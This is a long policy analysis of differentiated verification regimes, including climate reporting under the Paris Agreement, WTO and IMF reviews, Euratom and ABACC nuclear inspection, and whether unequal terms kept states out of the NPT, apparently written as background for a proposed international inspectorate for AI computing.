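Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose an AI inspectorate modeled on the OPCW, but they want signs of unusual computing to trigger inspections automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. The OPCW has no comparable trigger. A plant making a banned agent uses much the same power and equipment as one making weedkiller, so somebody has to name the site to be inspected.

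## Heavier reporting duties for richer and larger states

Greenhouse gas emissions are harder to report than chemical production. A government can ask each chemical company what it makes, but it has to estimate what every power station, cattle herd, rice field and rubbish dump gives off, which takes surveys, statisticians and years of records. Germany has all of these, but many poorer countries rely on a few trained people, and on foreign consultants for the harder calculations.

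Supporters of heavier duties for richer and larger states argue that rich countries have put most of the extra carbon dioxide into the air and can most easily afford to account for it. These countries' figures also matter more, since an error of 1% in the American total is larger than the entire emissions of many small countries. A poor government that had to meet the full standard at once might refuse to report or submit guesses, so supporters think it is better to accept a short report now and expect a longer one later.

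These duties involve reporting more than inspection. Climate treaties have no equivalent of the IAEA's inspectors, and the experts who review a country's figures can visit only with its consent.

### The list of 1992

The 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) lists its developed parties in Annex I, mainly the wealthy industrial countries of the time and the former communist states of Europe. These countries had to report their emissions every year, and teams of experts reviewed the figures. Other countries had to send a first general report within three years of joining or of receiving money for the work. The least developed countries could choose when to report.

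This left large gaps in reporting. China became the largest emitter of carbon dioxide around 2006, but by 2012 it had given the UN national inventories for only two years, 1994 and 2005. The parties did not ask developing countries for an update every two years until the 2010s.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 widened the difference because it set binding emission limits only for developed countries. Their inventories now helped determine whether they had met those limits, so reviewers could replace a poor estimate with a cautious one of their own, and a compliance committee could suspend a country's right to trade emission permits. Greece lost that right for about seven months in 2008 because its system for compiling its inventory did not meet the requirements.

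Annex I had much the same defect as the NPT's 1967 cut-off date. South Korea and Singapore kept lighter duties even after they became richer than several countries on the list.

### What the Paris Agreement asks, and of whom

The Paris Agreement of 2015 brought developed and developing countries under a single system. Under its Article 13, countries file a "biennial transparency report" every two years. The parties adopted the detailed rules in 2018 as decision 18/CMA.1, which appears in UNFCCC's *Modalities, procedures and guidelines for the transparency framework for action and support* (2018). In outline, they ask for this:

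| Content of the report | Developed countries | Developing countries | Least developed countries and small island states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory of emissions | Must | Must, with flexibility | May |
| Progress towards the country's own target | Must | Must, with flexibility | May |
| Climate impacts and adaptation | Should | Should | May |
| Money and other help given | Must | Should, if they give any | May |
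| Help needed and received | Not asked | Should | May |

The Agreement does not list which countries count as developed. According to UNFCCC's *Report on the 17th meeting* (2026), members of the Agreement's compliance committee disagree about how to identify developed countries when checking who must submit a separate notice on future climate finance. Some would accept a government's description of itself in its report, while others would use a list attached to the 1992 convention.

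A developing country decides for itself whether it needs flexibility. It has to name the rule it wants to relax, briefly explain what it lacks the capacity to do, and estimate when it will improve. Expert reviewers may not question the decision, the dates or the country's claim that it lacks capacity. They also may not judge whether any country's target is ambitious enough or its policies adequate. They can still check the rest of the report against the rules and recommend corrections.

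The review process is flexible too. The rules call for reviewers to visit a country for its first report and for at least two reports in every ten years. A developing country that lacks capacity can choose to have the reviewers work from a central office instead, and it gets three months to comment on their draft, while other countries get one.

The least developed countries and small island states have much wider discretion. The whole report is optional for them, so they need not explain anything. This group includes Singapore, which the UN counts as a small island developing state although it is one of the richest countries in the world, and which filed its first report even though it did not have to.

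### One inventory under both sets of rules

Suppose a developing country emits 200 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, meaning its greenhouse gases have the same warming effect as 200 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. It has promised to cut emissions from their 2010 level and files a report at the end of 2026.

| | Ordinary rule | With flexibility |
|---|---|---|
| Gases | Seven | Three: carbon dioxide, methane and nitrous oxide |
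| Years | Every year from 1990 to 2024 | 2010, and 2020 to 2023 |
| "Key categories" | The largest sources, up to 95% of emissions | The largest sources, up to 85% |
| Sources small enough to leave out | Under 100,000 tonnes each, and 200,000 together | Under 200,000 tonnes each, and 400,000 together |
| Uncertainty | A numerical estimate for all sources | A description for key categories, where data are lacking |

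Under the ordinary rule, the country must report a national total for each of seven gases in each of 35 years, or 245 figures, compared with 15 under flexibility.

Key categories are the sources that call for the most careful methods. In the simplest version of the test, officials rank the country's sources by size and add them up until they reach the threshold. Suppose coal power produces 35% of emissions, road transport 18%, cattle 14%, cement 10% and rice 8%. Those five total 85%, where a country using flexibility can stop. Under the ordinary 95% threshold, it would also have to include landfills at 5%, refineries at 3% and fertilised soils at 2%, making eight key categories.

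The country must report hydrofluorocarbons, the gases in many refrigerators, if its target covers them or if it trades emission cuts in them with other countries. Once it has reported them, it must keep doing so.

Most of these rules depend on a country's level of development, not its size. The exception is the rule on small sources, under which a source counts as negligible only if it is below both 0.05% of national emissions and 500,000 tonnes. For a country that emits 10 billion tonnes, the second limit is 0.005% of emissions, ten times stricter than the first. Both limits double for countries that use flexibility.

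### Who has filed

The first reports were due on 31 December 2024. Around 90 countries met the deadline, according to Green Network Asia's *Countries Submit the First Biennial Transparency Report for Climate Transparency*. Two months later the count had reached 105, or 78 with the European Union and its members counted as one (Pingault and Martius, 2025, *Assessing the first Biennial Transparency Reports submitted to the UNFCCC*). All 90 missing reports were due from countries outside Annex I.

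The convention's secretariat, which collects the reports, had 101 to work with in April 2025. That is fewer than the February total, probably because some countries had sent only parts of the package. According to UNFCCC's *2025 Synthesis Report of Biennial Transparency Reports* (2025), the 101 reports cover about 75% of 2020 emissions. None of them came from India, the third-largest emitter.

By 10 July 2026, 105 of the 119 parties with a binding duty (88%) had sent everything required. Of the 75 least developed and small island states, which have no such duty, 28 (37%) had filed. The gap can't be attributed to the duty alone, because the second group also includes the countries with the fewest staff.

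The Paris Agreement's compliance committee has little power to penalize governments that fail to report. It writes letters, offers consultations and points governments to sources of help, whereas Kyoto's committee could suspend a state's privileges, as it did with Greece. In 2025 the Paris committee opened 208 cases over missing reports and missing national targets, according to UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026). About 59 cases were still open in August 2026, according to C2ES, an American climate policy group. Twelve governments had not answered any of the committee's letters.

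Of the 66 developing countries in the secretariat's synthesis, 47 used at least one of the 12 flexibility provisions, and 25 set out plans for improving later reports. The country lists in UNFCCC's *Biennial transparency reports and national inventory reports* (2025) suggest that reports are thinnest on projections of future emissions, which the rules encourage but do not require from developing countries with limited capacity. The secretariat drew on 102 parties for information about national targets but only 53 for projections. Brazil, China and Mexico had all filed reports, but none of them is among the 53.

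Reviewing the reports also takes time. Experts had conducted 84 reviews by July 2026. The other stage is a public session where governments question each other. UNFCCC's *Record number of countries present climate progress through transparency reports* (2026) describes the largest session so far, in June 2026, when 37 countries, including China, presented their reports and received 148 questions from 25 governments. Even after the next session, in November, 108 parties will still be waiting to present.

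### The United States leaves

The United States filed its first report in December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration. President Trump gave notice of withdrawal from the Paris Agreement the following month, and the withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026. The second round of reports is due on 31 December 2026, but the United States is no longer required to submit one.

As an Annex I country, the United States still had to submit an inventory every year under the 1992 convention, but it missed the April 2025 deadline. The Environmental Protection Agency had compiled the figures, and the Environmental Defense Fund obtained them under freedom-of-information law and published them. In January 2026 Trump ordered withdrawal from the convention as well, which takes effect a year after formal notice.

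So the United States, which has emitted more than any other country over history, now reports less than Ghana. American researchers and companies still publish a lot of energy data, from which outsiders can estimate most of the country's carbon dioxide emissions. Methane leaks and farming emissions are harder to reconstruct without the government's own surveys. The departure also reduces the secretariat's funding, because the United States had been due to pay about a fifth of its core budget. At its July meeting, the compliance committee stressed that expert reviews need sufficient funding.

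### Two systems that review the largest most

The World Trade Organization (WTO) and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) also ask more of some members, but they go by economic weight.

The WTO reviews every member's trade policies, and its founding agreement ties the frequency to the member's share of world trade. The WTO reviews the four largest traders (China, the European Union, Japan and the United States) every three years, the next 16 every five years, and the rest every seven, though the least developed members may have longer gaps. Until 2019 the intervals were two, four and six years. The top four are reviewed just over twice as often as members on the seven-year cycle, although their trade may be a thousand times larger.

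For each review, the government submits a statement and the WTO's staff write a longer study. Other members then ask questions at a meeting. Under the agreement, nobody may use a review to enforce obligations or as the basis of a legal dispute, which makes it easier for a large member to accept one. China, which joined in 2001, had seven reviews between 2006 and 2018 despite calling itself a developing country.

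After the 2008 financial crisis, the IMF made reviews compulsory for jurisdictions with systemically important financial sectors. It and the World Bank had been assessing countries' financial systems since 1999, examining how banks would cope with a shock and how well officials supervise them. These assessments were voluntary, and the United States had not completed one when its mortgage market set off the crisis. In September 2010 the IMF's board made the part on financial stability mandatory every five years for 25 jurisdictions, and in 2013 it raised the number to 29. Since 2021 the requirement has covered 47 jurisdictions, with 32 assessed every five years and 15 every ten.

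The IMF's staff choose which jurisdictions must undergo financial stability assessments by the size of their financial sectors and their links with others, so Luxembourg and Hong Kong were on the first list with the United States and China. This is closer to inspection by hazard than by wealth. A country can't leave the list by saying it lacks capacity, but governments can still limit the assessors' access to confidential data on individual banks.

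| | Paris Agreement | WTO trade reviews | IMF stability assessments |
|---|---|---|---|
| What decides the burden | Developed or developing status, and declared capacity | Share of world trade | Size and links of the financial sector |
| Who applies the test | Largely the country itself | The WTO, from trade figures | The IMF |
| Who writes the main account | The country | The country and WTO staff, separately | IMF staff |
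| Penalty for a poor result | None | None | None |

The last row helps explain why large states accept heavier duties. Both organisations also offer benefits their members want, and a government would have to give those up to escape the reviews. A treaty that sent the most reviewers to the states with the most AI computing would be more like these two systems than like the Paris rules.

### Poor data, or more countries

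Critics of self-chosen flexibility say it gives governments no reason to improve. Reviewers can't test a claim of incapacity, and a government that misses its own date for improvement can set another. Saudi Arabia can claim the same relief as Ghana. Some governments also use claims of incapacity as a bargaining position. Pakistan's Ministry of Climate Change records that, in the talks on carbon markets, Pakistan joined the Like-Minded Developing Countries in pressing for fewer reporting requirements, arguing that developing nations lack capacity. That bloc includes China and India, which have the technical capacity to run space programmes.

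Defenders of flexibility point out that even its minimum, reporting the three main greenhouse gases for every year since 2020, is far more than China had provided by 2012. By June 2026, 91 developing countries had filed reports, according to UNFCCC's *Experience and challenges related to implementing Article 13 of the Paris Agreement* (2026). Many told the secretariat that preparing the report had taught their officials how the system works and shown them where their data were weak. One said it planned to rely less on flexibility over time.

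The same governments describe problems that a stricter rule would not solve. Money from the Global Environment Facility, the fund that pays for much of this work, often arrives late. Projects end, trained staff leave, and consultants take their knowledge with them. Small island states complain that the reporting software was built for bigger emitters. One country asked for clearer guidance on flexibility, so that using it would help rather than hinder reporting.

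The participation figures support the defenders' case but don't prove it, because nobody knows how many of the 105 would have filed under a uniform rule. Some would surely have sent the same report and called it complete. A missing country also leaves a larger gap in the world's data than a report that covers three gases instead of seven. Accepting less detailed reports from Ghana or Bhutan in exchange for their participation therefore seems worthwhile.

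Flexibility looks worse for large middle-income countries, whose figures matter to everyone and whose governments could afford the full report. The parties could keep it only for countries below a certain level of emissions, or let each claim to it lapse after two reports unless reviewers agree to an extension. They could also copy the WTO and have international staff write part of each country's report, which would save small governments work and give large ones less control over the result. The parties have to begin reviewing the rules by 2028, but they make these decisions by consensus, so China would have to agree to any change.

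## Regional inspection by Euratom and ABACC

Under the Paris Agreement, expert reviewers can visit a country only if its government agrees, and governments often worry more about who is visiting than about what they will ask. Supporters of regional inspection argue that a state will give more access to a partner, or to a body it helps to run, than to officials from a distant organisation in which its rivals have a vote. They also argue that a neighbour knows the local industry well enough to notice something odd and has the most to fear if a suspicion proves right.

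Two regional bodies, Euratom (the European Atomic Energy Community) in the European Union and ABACC in Argentina and Brazil, inspect nuclear material. Both work alongside the IAEA, so neither shows what regional inspectors would achieve on their own.

### Inspectors employed by the European Commission

France, West Germany, Italy and the Benelux countries founded Euratom in 1957, and its inspectors started work in 1960, a decade before the NPT took effect. They are permanent officials of the European Commission, the EU's executive. In 2016 Euratom had more than 130 inspectors, of many nationalities, who made 1,167 inspections, almost a tenth of them unannounced. They monitor around 700 installations and more than 1,500 small holders of nuclear material.

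Euratom inspectors have unusually strong legal powers. The European Union's *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) gives them access "at all times" to every place, record and person that deals with nuclear material. The Commission consults a government only once, before an inspector's first assignment in that country. The government may send its own officials along, but they must not delay the visit. If anyone refuses entry, the Commission asks the president of the EU's Court of Justice for an order, which must be decided on within three days. In an emergency the Commission can issue the order itself and seek approval afterwards. It can also punish a company directly by putting it under outside administration for up to four months or taking away its nuclear material. By contrast, if a state refuses an IAEA special inspection, the agency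 can only take the matter to its Board.

The Euratom Treaty applies to members with and without nuclear weapons. It forbids discrimination based on the intended use of nuclear material, and exempts only material that a member is processing for defence or has stored at a military site. Euratom also checks whether material has been diverted from the use its holder declared, which is a broader test than the IAEA's. If France secretly moved civil plutonium to its weapons laboratories, it would breach European law but not the NPT.

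The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025) exempts French defence plants. If a plant may serve both civil and military purposes, the rules still cover the civil material inside, and the Commission and France agree on how inspection will work. France is also excused from some of other members' duties, such as giving notice before it processes old nuclear waste again.

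France looks much more heavily inspected when Euratom's inspections are counted alongside the IAEA's 61 person-days there in 2024. *Implementation of Safeguards Inspection Regimes in Euratom Member States* (Calvez, Bon Nguyen et al., 2021) collected answers from 13 countries for 2017 to 2019. France reported around 300 inspections a year by Euratom alone and around 20 that involved the IAEA. Japan reported around 400 by the IAEA, but the IAEA's own count for 2019 was 279, so Japan and the IAEA count inspections differently. By either count, international inspectors visit French plants about as often as Japanese ones.

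But the French inspections reassure fewer governments. Euratom's inspectors report to the Commission, and a government in Africa or Asia that wants to know about French plutonium has only the IAEA's finding on the three plants the agency selected.

### Sharing the work with the IAEA

The NPT obliged Euratom's non-weapon members to accept IAEA inspection, although Euratom already inspected them. They did not want two sets of inspectors, but during the NPT negotiations the Soviet Union objected that relying on Euratom would amount to self-inspection by Western allies.

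The compromise appears in the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement between Belgium, Denmark* (1973), or INFCIRC/193, which Euratom and seven non-weapon states concluded with the agency. Euratom collects the accounts and carries out inspections. The IAEA must verify Euratom's findings with independent measurements, but it must also take "due account" of how effective Euratom's system is, and both sides must avoid unnecessary duplication. The agreement took effect in 1977 and now covers all 26 non-weapon members of the EU. Japan, which has no regional partner, insisted on terms as favourable as Euratom's before it ratified the NPT in 1976.

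The IAEA and Euratom duplicated a good deal of work for 15 years. They sent joint teams to plutonium and enrichment plants, and at many other sites IAEA inspectors observed Euratom's. By the early 1990s the IAEA needed those inspectors elsewhere, to look for undeclared sites after Iraq's secret nuclear programme was discovered and to start inspections in the former Soviet republics. In April 1992 the two bodies agreed on a "New Partnership Approach". Under its rule of one job, one person, an inspector from either body takes a measurement, and both bodies use the result to reach separate conclusions. They also began to share equipment, laboratories and training.

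By 2016 about 60% of Euratom's inspections were joint inspections with the IAEA. Most of the rest were in France, where the IAEA seldom goes. Some overlap remains, partly because some member states also run their own inspectorates. Finland and the Czech Republic both do, and Calvez and colleagues found that these two made the most national inspections in 2019. A Finnish plant can therefore receive inspectors from three bodies. France, Belgium and Latvia have no national safeguards inspectorate.

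Unannounced inspections also affect the inspectorates' workload differently from country to country. They let the inspectorates make fewer visits overall in Belgium and Finland. In France, Euratom's inspection effort at power stations rose by about 60% after it began making unannounced visits there in 2013.

### Britain leaves

Euratom inspected Britain's civil nuclear sites and, according to the UK government's *Nuclear Safeguards Bill Fact Sheet Euratom Safeguards Inspections* (2018), also acted as the country's nuclear accounting system, to which every civil site sent its records. Britain left Euratom when it left the EU, and Euratom inspections ended with the transition period on 31 December 2020. By then Parliament had passed a new law, the Office for Nuclear Regulation had built a replacement system, and the government had negotiated a new agreement with the IAEA.

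Britain's replacement for Euratom inspection keeps the accounts in order, but foreign inspectors lost a legal right of access. Until 2020 Euratom officials could enter any British civil site, including the plutonium stores. Now only the British regulator has that right, so the delay in designating the Sellafield store for IAEA checks matters. Britain left the EU for reasons that had nothing to do with plutonium. A regional inspectorate tied to a wider political union risks losing access whenever a member falls out with the union over something else.

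### How Argentina and Brazil came to inspect each other

Argentina and Brazil, both under military rule, competed for influence in South America in the 1970s. They refused to join the NPT, which they considered discriminatory, and built enrichment plants that no foreigner inspected. Argentina announced in 1983 that it could enrich uranium, and Brazil did the same in 1987.

Relations had already begun to improve under the generals. The two countries settled a dispute over dams on the Paraná river in 1979 and signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980. After both returned to civilian government, their presidents began showing each other their most secret plants. José Sarney of Brazil visited the Argentine enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu in 1987, and Raúl Alfonsín of Argentina visited the Brazilian navy's centre at Aramar in 1988. In 1990 Sarney's successor, Fernando Collor, publicly sealed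 a deep shaft in the Amazon that the Brazilian military was widely thought to have dug for a nuclear test.

In July 1991 Argentina and Brazil signed a bilateral agreement that limited them to peaceful uses of nuclear energy and created ABACC to verify compliance. That December the two countries and ABACC signed a four-party agreement with the IAEA (INFCIRC/435), which took effect in March 1994. Under this agreement, as under the European one, the IAEA verifies the regional body's findings and takes its own measurements. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998, so both countries accepted inspection of all their nuclear material before they joined the treaty that normally requires it.

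The best evidence for regional inspection is that Argentina and Brazil, which had rejected the NPT's inspectors for over 20 years, let each other's inspectors in, and the IAEA followed within months. But outsiders were also pressing them. West Germany, whose industry was supplying the second reactor at Brazil's Angra power station, announced in 1990 that it would require full inspection of its nuclear customers, and both countries wanted foreign technology. Regional inspection probably made it easier for them to accept what their suppliers were already demanding.

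### How ABACC works

ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) describes a governing commission with two members each from Argentina and Brazil, and a secretariat of six Argentines and six Brazilians, with 11 support staff. The secretary and the deputy, one from each country, swap jobs every year.

Its 100 inspectors have other jobs, mostly in their own countries' nuclear industries, and ABACC calls them up for particular missions. Argentines inspect Brazilian plants and Brazilians inspect Argentine ones. In 2024 the secretariat called up 28 Argentines and 27 Brazilians, and its figures for the year were:

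| | Argentina | Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities under verification | 50 | 25 |
| Inspections | 52 | 60 |
| Unannounced inspections among these | 2 | 15 |
| Visits to check a plant's design | 39 | 22 |
| Inspector-days | 156 | 387 |
| Inspector-days per facility | 3 | 15 |

Brazil received two and a half times as much inspection as Argentina, although it had half as many facilities. Part of the difference was temporary, because spent fuel was being moved from the Angra 2 reactor into dry storage between April and September and inspectors had to be there almost continuously. Brazil also has three enrichment plants to Argentina's two, while more than half of Argentina's facilities are laboratories, stores and similar sites. So ABACC, although built on strict equality, inspects where the material and activity are, and neither government seems to treat the result as unfair.

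The pattern also means Argentines do more of the work. If the called-up inspectors did all the inspections, each Argentine spent about 14 days inspecting that year and each Brazilian about six.

The secretariat concluded that both countries had kept to the agreement in 2024. In 2025 it made 119 inspections, according to ABACC's website. A committee of the four parties that oversees the arrangement met in Rio de Janeiro in November 2026. ABACC has also improved inspection methods. Inspectors normally sample the uranium gas in an enrichment plant by drawing some off, but the gas is corrosive and difficult to ship. ABACC developed a method that captures the gas on alumina pellets instead, and first used it in an inspection in 2024.

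### The screens at Resende

The hardest case for the arrangement came from a commercial enrichment plant at Resende, in the state of Rio de Janeiro. An enrichment plant passes uranium gas through rows of fast-spinning centrifuges, joined by pipes into "cascades", which slowly raise the share of uranium-235. An operator could cheat in three main ways:

- take some of the declared product;
- feed in undeclared uranium and remove the extra product;
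- reconnect the pipes so that the gas passes through more stages and comes out rich enough for a bomb.

Inspectors catch the first by weighing and sampling the cylinders that go in and out. The other two are much easier to catch if inspectors can walk among the cascades, look at the pipes and wipe surfaces for stray particles.

Brazil had put up screens that hid the centrifuges. It said that its navy had designed the centrifuges and that it wanted to protect the technology from competitors. The IAEA asked for a full view, and the dispute became public in April 2004. Some American analysts suspected that Brazil was hiding the origin of the design, and officials in Washington worried that Iran, whose enrichment plant was then in dispute, would demand the same privilege.

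ABACC had already worked with screens at the navy's smaller enrichment plant at Aramar. In late 2004 the IAEA and Brazil agreed on a similar arrangement for Resende. Brazil made the screens smaller so that inspectors could see the pipes and valves leading to and from the centrifuges, but kept the centrifuges covered.

Inspectors could check whether anyone had reconnected a cascade, but they couldn't see how large the centrifuges were or how fast they might work. They were therefore less able to judge whether the plant could enrich more uranium than Brazil declared. Surprise visits and particle samples only partly make up for this.

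Brazil hid the centrifuges at Resende from its partner as well, which counts against the strongest version of the regional argument. ABACC's inspectors come from the neighbour's nuclear industry, so they understand what they are looking at, but that expertise also gives the host more reason to hide things from them.

### In place of an additional protocol

Neither Argentina nor Brazil has an additional protocol, which Brazil refuses partly in protest at the weapon states' failure to disarm. This became awkward when the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the countries that coordinate controls on nuclear exports, wanted its members to sell enrichment and reprocessing technology only to states that had one. Argentina and Brazil both belong to the group, which decides by consensus, so either could block the rule.

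In June 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted a rule that a buyer of enrichment or reprocessing technology must have an additional protocol or, "pending this", must be working with the IAEA under an approved regional accounting arrangement. Only ABACC fitted that description. Supporters could cite the rule as recognition that regional inspection is an adequate substitute, but the words "pending this" suggest that it was accepted only as a stopgap. Argentina and Brazil, the two countries ABACC inspects, also had an interest in the outcome and could veto the rule as members of the group.

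ABACC checks declared material often and closely, but the IAEA cannot draw its broader conclusion about Argentina or Brazil without an additional protocol, no matter how many inspections ABACC makes.

### Fuel for a submarine

Brazil's navy developed centrifuges largely because it wanted a nuclear-powered submarine, which it is still developing. Like South Korea, Brazil would then be a non-weapon state with nuclear fuel at sea, where inspectors cannot reach it.

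The two agreements have different rules for nuclear material used in propulsion. The European agreement has the usual exception for military uses other than explosives, under which IAEA inspection stops until the material returns to peaceful use. The four-party agreement instead refers to "special procedures" for propulsion, which Brazil has to arrange with the IAEA through ABACC. The terms are otherwise much the same, and neither agreement lets the IAEA demand classified details. Brazil opened talks with the IAEA on these procedures in 2022.

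A submarine's reactor core might be out of inspectors' reach for years, and the IAEA would then have to verify that all the fuel had been returned. Brazil says it will use uranium enriched to less than 20%, which would need further enrichment before it could be used in a bomb. ABACC may have a stronger claim than the IAEA to follow the fuel, because ABACC describes its system as covering all nuclear material in all nuclear activities in both countries. It is unclear how much access Argentine inspectors would have aboard a Brazilian warship. Any terms the IAEA agrees will interest South Korea and governments that worry about South Korea.

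### Collusion, duplication and trust

The objection that neighbours may collude has a European example. In November 1957, eight months after their countries signed the Euratom treaty, the defence ministers of France, West Germany and Italy secretly agreed to work together on nuclear weapons. Charles de Gaulle ended the scheme when he returned to power the next year. Even if European inspectors had been at work by then, they might not have reported a project that three of their six governments supported. Argentina and Brazil could collude more simply, since each supplies the other's inspectors.

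Defenders reply that the IAEA checks both bodies, so colluding governments would have to deceive it as well. This is a good answer as long as the IAEA keeps making its own measurements. The more it relies on its partners' readings to save work, the weaker the answer becomes, because it will also miss what they miss. Defenders who make this argument also concede that regional inspection needs a global inspectorate behind it.

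This makes the complaint about duplication less serious. Some repetition guards against collusion, and joint teams keep the cost down. ABACC owns 47 of the 80 surveillance cameras in Argentina and Brazil, and it shares much of the equipment with the IAEA. In France, Euratom makes hundreds of visits that the IAEA would not make.

A harder objection to regional inspection is that few rivals trust each other enough to accept it. India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear sites every January since 1992, but neither lets the other inspect them. North and South Korea renounced nuclear weapons, enrichment and reprocessing in a joint declaration that took effect in February 1992, and agreed to inspect each other. Their negotiators spent the rest of the year arguing over which sites to open and whether either side could demand a visit at short notice, and neither side ever inspected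 the other.

Argentina and Brazil started from an easier position than ABACC's admirers sometimes suggest. They had not fought a war against each other since 1852, they had settled their main dispute before they discussed inspections, and neither had nuclear weapons to give up. Inspection seems to have reinforced an improvement in relations that was already under way, and the Korean case suggests that it cannot easily start one.

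### What needed a matched pair

Much of ABACC's design, including its equal seats, alternating secretaries and mutual inspections, works only for two states of roughly equal standing that both have nuclear facilities to inspect. If Brazil had paired with Uruguay, which has no nuclear power stations, Brazilians would have had almost nothing to inspect in return for opening their own plants. With a third member, ABACC would also have to decide who inspects whom, and two members could side against the third. For mutual inspection of AI, the United States and China would meet the requirement of comparable industries but not that of settled relations.

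Euratom can cover countries as different as Luxembourg and France because its inspectors work for neither government, and a country with one laboratory accepts only as much inspection as that laboratory warrants. The European Commission's *New Euratom Safeguards Regulation* (2025) describes how the latest rules further lighten the duties of small users. Euratom depends on a court whose orders governments obey and a common executive that can punish companies inside member states. The EU's members accepted both as part of a much larger bargain over trade and law, and no government has offered such powers to an arms control body alone.

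## Does unequal inspection keep states out of treaties?

Argentina and Brazil joined the NPT in the 1990s after rejecting it for more than 20 years, although its terms had not changed. One interpretation is that unfair terms kept two important states out of the treaty for a generation. Another is that governments join when membership benefits them and complain about the terms anyway, so their complaints predict very little about whether they will join.

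Unequal inspection could do four kinds of harm:

- A state might not join the treaty.
- A member might refuse later additions, such as the additional protocol.
- A member might obstruct inspectors.
- A member might leave.

A government that would never leave the NPT may still refuse a protocol for decades, so the membership figures alone cannot answer the question.

### What West Germany, Italy and Japan won

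The loudest early objections to the Non-Proliferation Treaty came from American allies. In 1967 the West German chancellor, Kurt Georg Kiesinger, complained of "atomic complicity" between Washington and Moscow, and his finance minister, Franz Josef Strauss, compared the treaty to Versailles. Italy objected to making the treaty permanent, because a country would have to give up nuclear weapons forever in return for promises that others might not keep. Japan worried about its nuclear industry and about being ranked below China, which had tested its first bomb in 1964.

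These governments had leverage, because a treaty without West Germany would have been of little use to the Soviet Union. The superpowers' identical drafts of August 1967 left the article on inspection blank, since they could not yet agree on how to treat Euratom. The final text let groups of states negotiate with the IAEA together, as the Euratom countries wanted, and required that inspection not hamper a country's economic development. The treaty would run for 25 years, as Italy wanted, and the parties would then decide whether to extend it.

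States kept bargaining over inspections after signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty. West Germany said it would ratify only once the IAEA and Euratom had a satisfactory agreement, and the industrial states helped write the 1971 model safeguards agreement, which limits routine inspectors to agreed "strategic points".

| State | Signed | Ratified | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | January 1969 | May 1975 | 6 years 3 months |
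| West Germany | November 1969 | May 1975 | 5 years 5 months |
| Japan | February 1970 | June 1976 | 6 years 4 months |

All three states joined without winning equal status. They settled for lighter inspection of their own industries and the weapon states' voluntary offers to accept inspection. This supports the bargaining account, though the unequal terms probably delayed the treaty by some years.

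Other circumstances also favored joining. West Germany signed five weeks after Willy Brandt became chancellor with a policy of reconciliation with the Soviet bloc. All three countries relied on American military protection, which made a bomb of their own less necessary and a quarrel with Washington riskier. The European ratifications came three days before the treaty's first review conference, where only parties could participate fully.

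### India and the other outsiders

India is the strongest case for the view that inequality keeps states out of treaties. In 1965 it and other non-aligned countries persuaded the UN General Assembly to ask for a treaty with an acceptable balance of obligations between nuclear and non-nuclear powers. India judged that the NPT lacked this balance, refused to sign it, and has called it discriminatory ever since.

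But India also had a security problem that equal inspection would not have solved. It had lost a border war to China in 1962, two years before China's first nuclear test. In 1967 Indian envoys asked the nuclear powers for a guarantee against nuclear attack and got nothing they thought they could rely on. A government in that position might have refused even a fair treaty if it required giving up the option of a bomb.

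India's choices about other treaties help distinguish the two motives. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) both impose the same ban on every party.

| State | NPT (two classes) | Chemical Weapons Convention (one class) | CTBT (one class) |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Never joined | Party | Not signed |
| Pakistan | Never joined | Party | Not signed |
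| Israel | Never joined | Signed, not ratified | Signed, not ratified |
| Egypt | Party | Not signed | Signed, not ratified |
| North Korea | Joined in 1985, announced withdrawal in 2003 | Not signed | Not signed |

India gave up a chemical stockpile under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which suggests that it will accept intrusive inspection when everyone else does. Yet it rejected the nuclear test ban in 1996. Indian diplomats said that treaty was discriminatory too, because countries that had already tested many bombs could keep improving them by computer simulation, and they wanted a timetable for disarmament. Israel, Egypt and North Korea stayed out of the chemical treaty, even though its terms are equal. Egypt says it will not join while Israel remains outside the NPT. These choices follow each state's security worries more closely than the fairness of the terms.

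France and China stayed out of the NPT until 1992, although it offered them the privileged status of nuclear-weapon states. China denounced the treaty as discriminatory during that time, so a state can object to discrimination even when it stands to gain from it.

The NPT has 191 parties, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), which counts North Korea because the legality of its withdrawal is disputed. Palestine was the most recent to join, in 2015. The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 parties, so unequal terms seem to have kept almost no states out of the NPT in the long run.

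Unequal terms may have slowed the NPT's growth. It had about 130 parties in 1985, 17 years after it opened for signature, when the UN had 159 members. The Chemical Weapons Convention had 188 in 2009, 16 years after it opened, when the UN had 192. The Convention's equal terms may explain some of that difference, but the Convention also opened just after the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow were cooperating and few governments still wanted chemical weapons.

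### What statistical studies can separate

Researchers who compare many countries face a selection problem. States that do not want nuclear weapons are the most likely to join the NPT, so members would build fewer of them than non-members even if the treaty had no effect.

Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016), in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, tried to correct for this. They estimated each country's general willingness to make international commitments from its record of joining other treaties. They then followed non-nuclear states year by year and compared NPT members with non-members that had a similar willingness. Members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, and the result held in several versions of the test.

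This is decent evidence that the treaty restrains its members despite its inequality. But a general willingness to sign treaties is not the only other factor. When the United States presses an ally to ratify and promises to defend it, the pressure and the promise may explain both the signature and the restraint. Foreign aid and reactor sales raise the same problem, because they may go to countries that were already cooperative.

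Kroenig (2016), in *US Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation*, tested a different part of the argument, that others will cooperate more if the nuclear powers disarm. He compared the size of the American arsenal over time with whether other states sought nuclear weapons, whether suppliers gave sensitive nuclear help, and how governments voted on proliferation in the Security Council. He found no sign that other states behaved better when the American arsenal was smaller. But his measure is the same for every country in a given year, and the arsenal shrank fastest as the Cold War ended, so its effect is hard to separate from those of other changes at the time.

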